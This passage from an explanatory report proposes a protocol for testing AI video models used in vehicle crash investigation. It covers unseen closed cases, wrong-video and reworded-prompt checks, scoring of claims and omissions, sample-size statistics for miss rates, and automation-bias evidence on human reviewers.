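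A recent Texas lawsuit shows why the prompts should be part of the record. People harmed by a factory explosion are suing 3M and others, and allege that 3M's expert used ChatGPT to create more than 80% of a report. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026) quotes one of the prompts: "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion at Watson Grinding." Because this prompt specified the conclusion, a good benchmark score would not justify trusting the answer.

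### A test protocol

Researchers have tried most parts of a good test separately, on different models and recordings. The protocol below is a proposal for combining them. The last column shows which steps researchers have tried and which are still only proposals for crash investigation.

| Step | What it guards against | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Closed cases newer than the model's training data | The model repeating a published finding | Proposal |
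| 2. Independent human coders | Reference answers that copy a model's mistakes | Tried by Teoh and colleagues on crash reports |
| 3. Ordinary clips | A model that reports an event in every clip | Tried by Trinci and colleagues and Vasileva |
| 4. Missing and wrong video | Answers that do not depend on the evidence | Tried by Korkut and colleagues (missing) and Sethuraman and colleagues (wrong) |
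| 5. Reworded questions | Answers that depend on the phrasing | Tried by Manalu and colleagues |
| 6. Repeated runs | Answers that change by chance | Tried by Xu and colleagues and Vasileva |
| 7. Scoring each claim and counting omissions | Fluent accounts with hidden errors | Tried by Mahawatta Dona and colleagues on still images; proposal for whole crashes |
| 8. A fixed model version | Results that no longer apply after an update | Proposal as a condition of use |
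| 9. A trial beside human investigators | A tool that makes investigators less accurate | Proposal |

Test cases should come from closed investigations, so the tester can compare the model's answer with an official finding. The cases must also be new to the model. The Cruise crash would make a poor test because a current model has probably learned about the dragging from news coverage and published reports. The tester should also turn off web search so the model can't look up the case.

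A tool should be tested on closed cases that its model did not see in training, but major investigations often take a year or more, so few will have closed since a recent model's training ended. Closed cases whose video and findings were never public are a practical substitute. An agency or fleet operator could keep a set of them sealed and use it only for testing, under terms that prevent the model's provider from training on it.

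How people found the test cases also affects what the test can measure. If every case comes from recordings saved by a hard-braking trigger, the test cannot measure how well the model finds events the trigger missed. Police reports and insurance claims could supply some of those missed events.

To set the reference answers, at least two people should code each case without seeing the model's answer or each other's. The official finding is a third source, but it can contain errors. For example, the summary of Exponent's report on the Cruise crash contained a timing error. Cases on which informed people still disagree should stay in the test under a separate label, such as the "maybe" code that Teoh and colleagues used, because removing them would make the test easier than a real investigation.

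The tester should run each question with the correct video, with no video and with a video of a different crash, keeping the written report the same. Without a video, the model should decline to describe one. With the wrong video, it should flag that the video and the report do not match.

Suppose a model gives the correct order of events in 80 of 100 cases with the right video, and gives the same order in 55 of those cases with the wrong video. In those 55 cases, it was probably following the report or guessing, so its answers would not independently confirm the report.

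**Changing the question.** The test should include neutral rewordings of the question and pairs of rewordings that lean in opposite directions. For example, one version could ask for evidence that the driver caused the crash, and the other for evidence that the software did. The two answers may emphasise different facts, but the speeds, times and order of events should be the same. If they differ, the investigator cannot rely on either answer. Manalu and colleagues tested neutral rewordings, but the opposed pairs are a proposal.

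Running the tool several times on the same crash shows whether its answer changes, but it does not add cases to the test. The tester should report how often the answer changed and count each crash once when calculating accuracy, even if the tool analysed it fifteen times.

**Scoring the account.** A person first divides the model's account into separate claims, and makes a list of relevant facts from the reference answer. Two scores follow:

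Claim accuracy = supported claims / all claims in the account

Completeness = relevant facts in the account / all relevant facts

The account "The car braked, struck the pedestrian and stopped" makes three claims, all true of the Cruise crash, so its claim accuracy is 100%. If the reference also lists that the car moved off again and dragged her, the account includes three of five facts, so its completeness is 60%. Even 60% is too high, because the two missing facts are the most important. Before the test begins, the coders should mark the facts that an account must include to pass, whatever its other scores.

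High accuracy on individual claims can still leave many accounts with a mistake. If an account contains 20 claims and each is independently 97% reliable, the probability that all are correct is:

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

Only 54% of accounts would be free of false claims. For 95% of accounts to have none, each claim would need about a 99.7% chance of being true. In practice, one misread image can cause several false claims in the same account. Such clustering would leave more accounts without false claims, but the rest would contain more of them. Neither calculation includes omissions.

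A test result applies only to the combination of model version, prompt, settings and frame-sampling method that was tested. The tester should record all of these, along with every output. Nguyen and colleagues found that two versions of the same driving model responded very differently to changes in their own written reasons, so the tester should repeat the test after even a minor update.

A company that provides a model online can change or withdraw it, perhaps years before a court asks someone to reproduce the result. An openly available model stored on the investigator's own computers avoids this problem, but it may be less accurate than the best commercial models. With a commercial model, the investigator can at least save the inputs and outputs and rerun the sealed cases whenever the provider announces a change.

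### How many cases are enough

A perfect test result does not mean that a model never misses an event. Suppose its true miss rate is p. The probability that it misses none of n independent events is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tool misses none of the n events in a test, the upper limit on its true miss rate with 95% confidence is the value of p for which (1 − p)^n = 0.05. With 300 events, p is about 0.01, so a test with no misses is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of events gives approximately the same limit.

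| Upper limit on the miss rate | Events needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

One miss in 300 events raises the upper limit on the true miss rate to about 1.6%. The Nexar test set that Trinci and colleagues used seems to have contained only 76 events, so even a model that found all of them could have a true miss rate of nearly 4%.

These limits assume independent events, and crash clips often are not. Ten clips from different cameras at the same crash share the lighting, the vehicles and the movement. Survey statisticians adjust for this with an effective sample size:

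Effective sample = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of clips per crash and r is the correlation, from 0 to 1, between results for clips from the same crash. If 300 clips come from 30 crashes and r is 0.5, the effective sample is 300 / 5.5, or about 55. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 5% rather than 1%.

An overall limit on the miss rate can also hide a higher rate for some kinds of event. If only 30 of the 300 events involve pedestrians at night and the model finds all 30, its miss rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%. An investigator who mainly handles such events needs a test with many more of them. The tester should choose the groups in advance, because anyone who checks enough groups afterwards will find some in which the model did well by luck.

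### When events are rare

On their own clips, Trinci and colleagues reported a precision of 81.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, and 93.3% for their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL. Slightly more than half of those clips seem to have contained an event, and precision falls when events are rarer.

The table applies the two models' false alarm rates, about 17% and 7%, to a million clips, of which one in 1,000 contains an event.

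| Result | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Real events found | 633 | 873 |
| Real events missed | 367 | 127 |
| False alarms | About 169,000 | About 70,000 |
| Share of flags that are real | About 1 in 270 | About 1 in 80 |

At a minute per flag, reviewers would need about 2,800 hours with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1,200 with the fine-tuned model. Watching all million clips at the same pace would take about 16,700 hours, so both models would save a great deal of work, but they would miss some events. Current models may do better. The rates could also differ on everyday driving, because the researchers cut every clip around its strongest braking or acceleration.

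The fine-tuned model would need a false alarm rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be real. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would take about 3,400 independent ordinary clips with no false alarms, so a test with 100 or 200 ordinary clips is far too small.

A cheaper solution is to filter out ordinary clips before they reach the model. If a telemetry filter raised the share of events from one in 1,000 to one in 20, about 40% of the fine-tuned model's flags would be real, assuming its recall and false alarm rate did not change. Both might well get worse, because the ordinary clips that pass the filter would be the ones that most resemble crashes. Testing should therefore cover the filter and the model together, and include a count of the events the filter discards.

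Spot checks of the unflagged clips would reveal few missed events. In the example, the fine-tuned model leaves about 929,000 clips unflagged, and 127 of them contain an event, or about one in 7,300. Someone who watched 1,000 unflagged clips chosen at random would have only about a 13% chance of finding at least one missed event. Comparing the model's flags with repair bills, insurance claims and injury reports would be more efficient, though near-collisions would rarely appear in those records.

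### Whether people catch the errors

Human review of a model's output is a common safeguard, and the NTSB's policy depends on it. There seems to be no published study of how often crash investigators catch a multimodal model's mistakes, but research in other fields gives reasons to doubt this safeguard.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor instruments in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it, even though the instruments showed all the information they needed. This is the closest parallel to a model leaving something out of a crash account, although students in a laboratory have less reason to be careful than professional investigators.

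Professionals can also defer to a wrong answer. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The table gives the percentage of scans the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | AI rating correct | AI rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
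| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. A crash investigator usually has more time and more kinds of evidence, so might resist a wrong suggestion better. But a detailed account of a crash could be more persuasive than a single rating.

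Reviewers may also miss real events when nearly all of the flagged clips are false alarms. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage scans. The participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. With one real event in every 80 flags, a crash reviewer would be working at close to that 1% rate. An impact is often more obvious than a tool in a cluttered bag, but a light contact or a near-collision may not be.

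A tester can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting mistakes in the accounts they check. If reviewers find 45 of 60 planted mistakes, their measured catch rate is 75%, and the true rate is plausibly between about 63% and 84%. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong and reviewers correct three-quarters of the errors, 0.75% of claims remain wrong. About 86% of 20-claim accounts would then contain no false claims, compared with 54% without review.

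That calculation assumes that reviewers never "correct" a true claim and that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. Some of the planted errors should therefore be real errors the model made on earlier cases. Others should be omissions, made by deleting a true statement, because omissions are the hardest errors to catch.

### A trial beside investigators

Xu and colleagues compared their crash reconstruction system with two researchers on old cases, with the system and the researchers working separately. This comparison can show whether the system or the researchers were more accurate, but not whether an investigator does better or worse with the tool. A proposed trial could test that in two stages.

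In the first stage, the model analyses new cases in parallel with the normal investigation. Its output stays sealed until the investigators have finished, so it cannot mislead them, and using new cases ensures that the model has not seen them before. Comparing the two analyses shows what each missed. Someone who knows the evidence but not which account came from the model should judge the differences, so that a claim is not rejected merely because a machine produced it.

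In the second stage, the tester randomly assigns each investigator some closed cases to analyse with the tool and others to analyse without it. The tester then compares accuracy, omissions and working time. Time alone would be a poor measure because an investigator who accepted the model's account without checking it would finish fastest.

The order in which investigators work is worth testing separately. One group could write down the main events before reading the model's account, while another reads the account first. Writing first takes longer, but it gives investigators an independent account to compare with the model's. If an event appears in only one of the two, they know which seconds of video to watch again.

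The agency should set its error limits before either stage begins. For sorting, these might be a maximum miss rate for collisions with people and a maximum number of false alarms per day. For reconstruction, one limit might be that the tool omits no fact the coders marked as critical. If the tool fails and the agency adjusts it, a fair retest would need new cases, because the changes would be tailored to the old ones.
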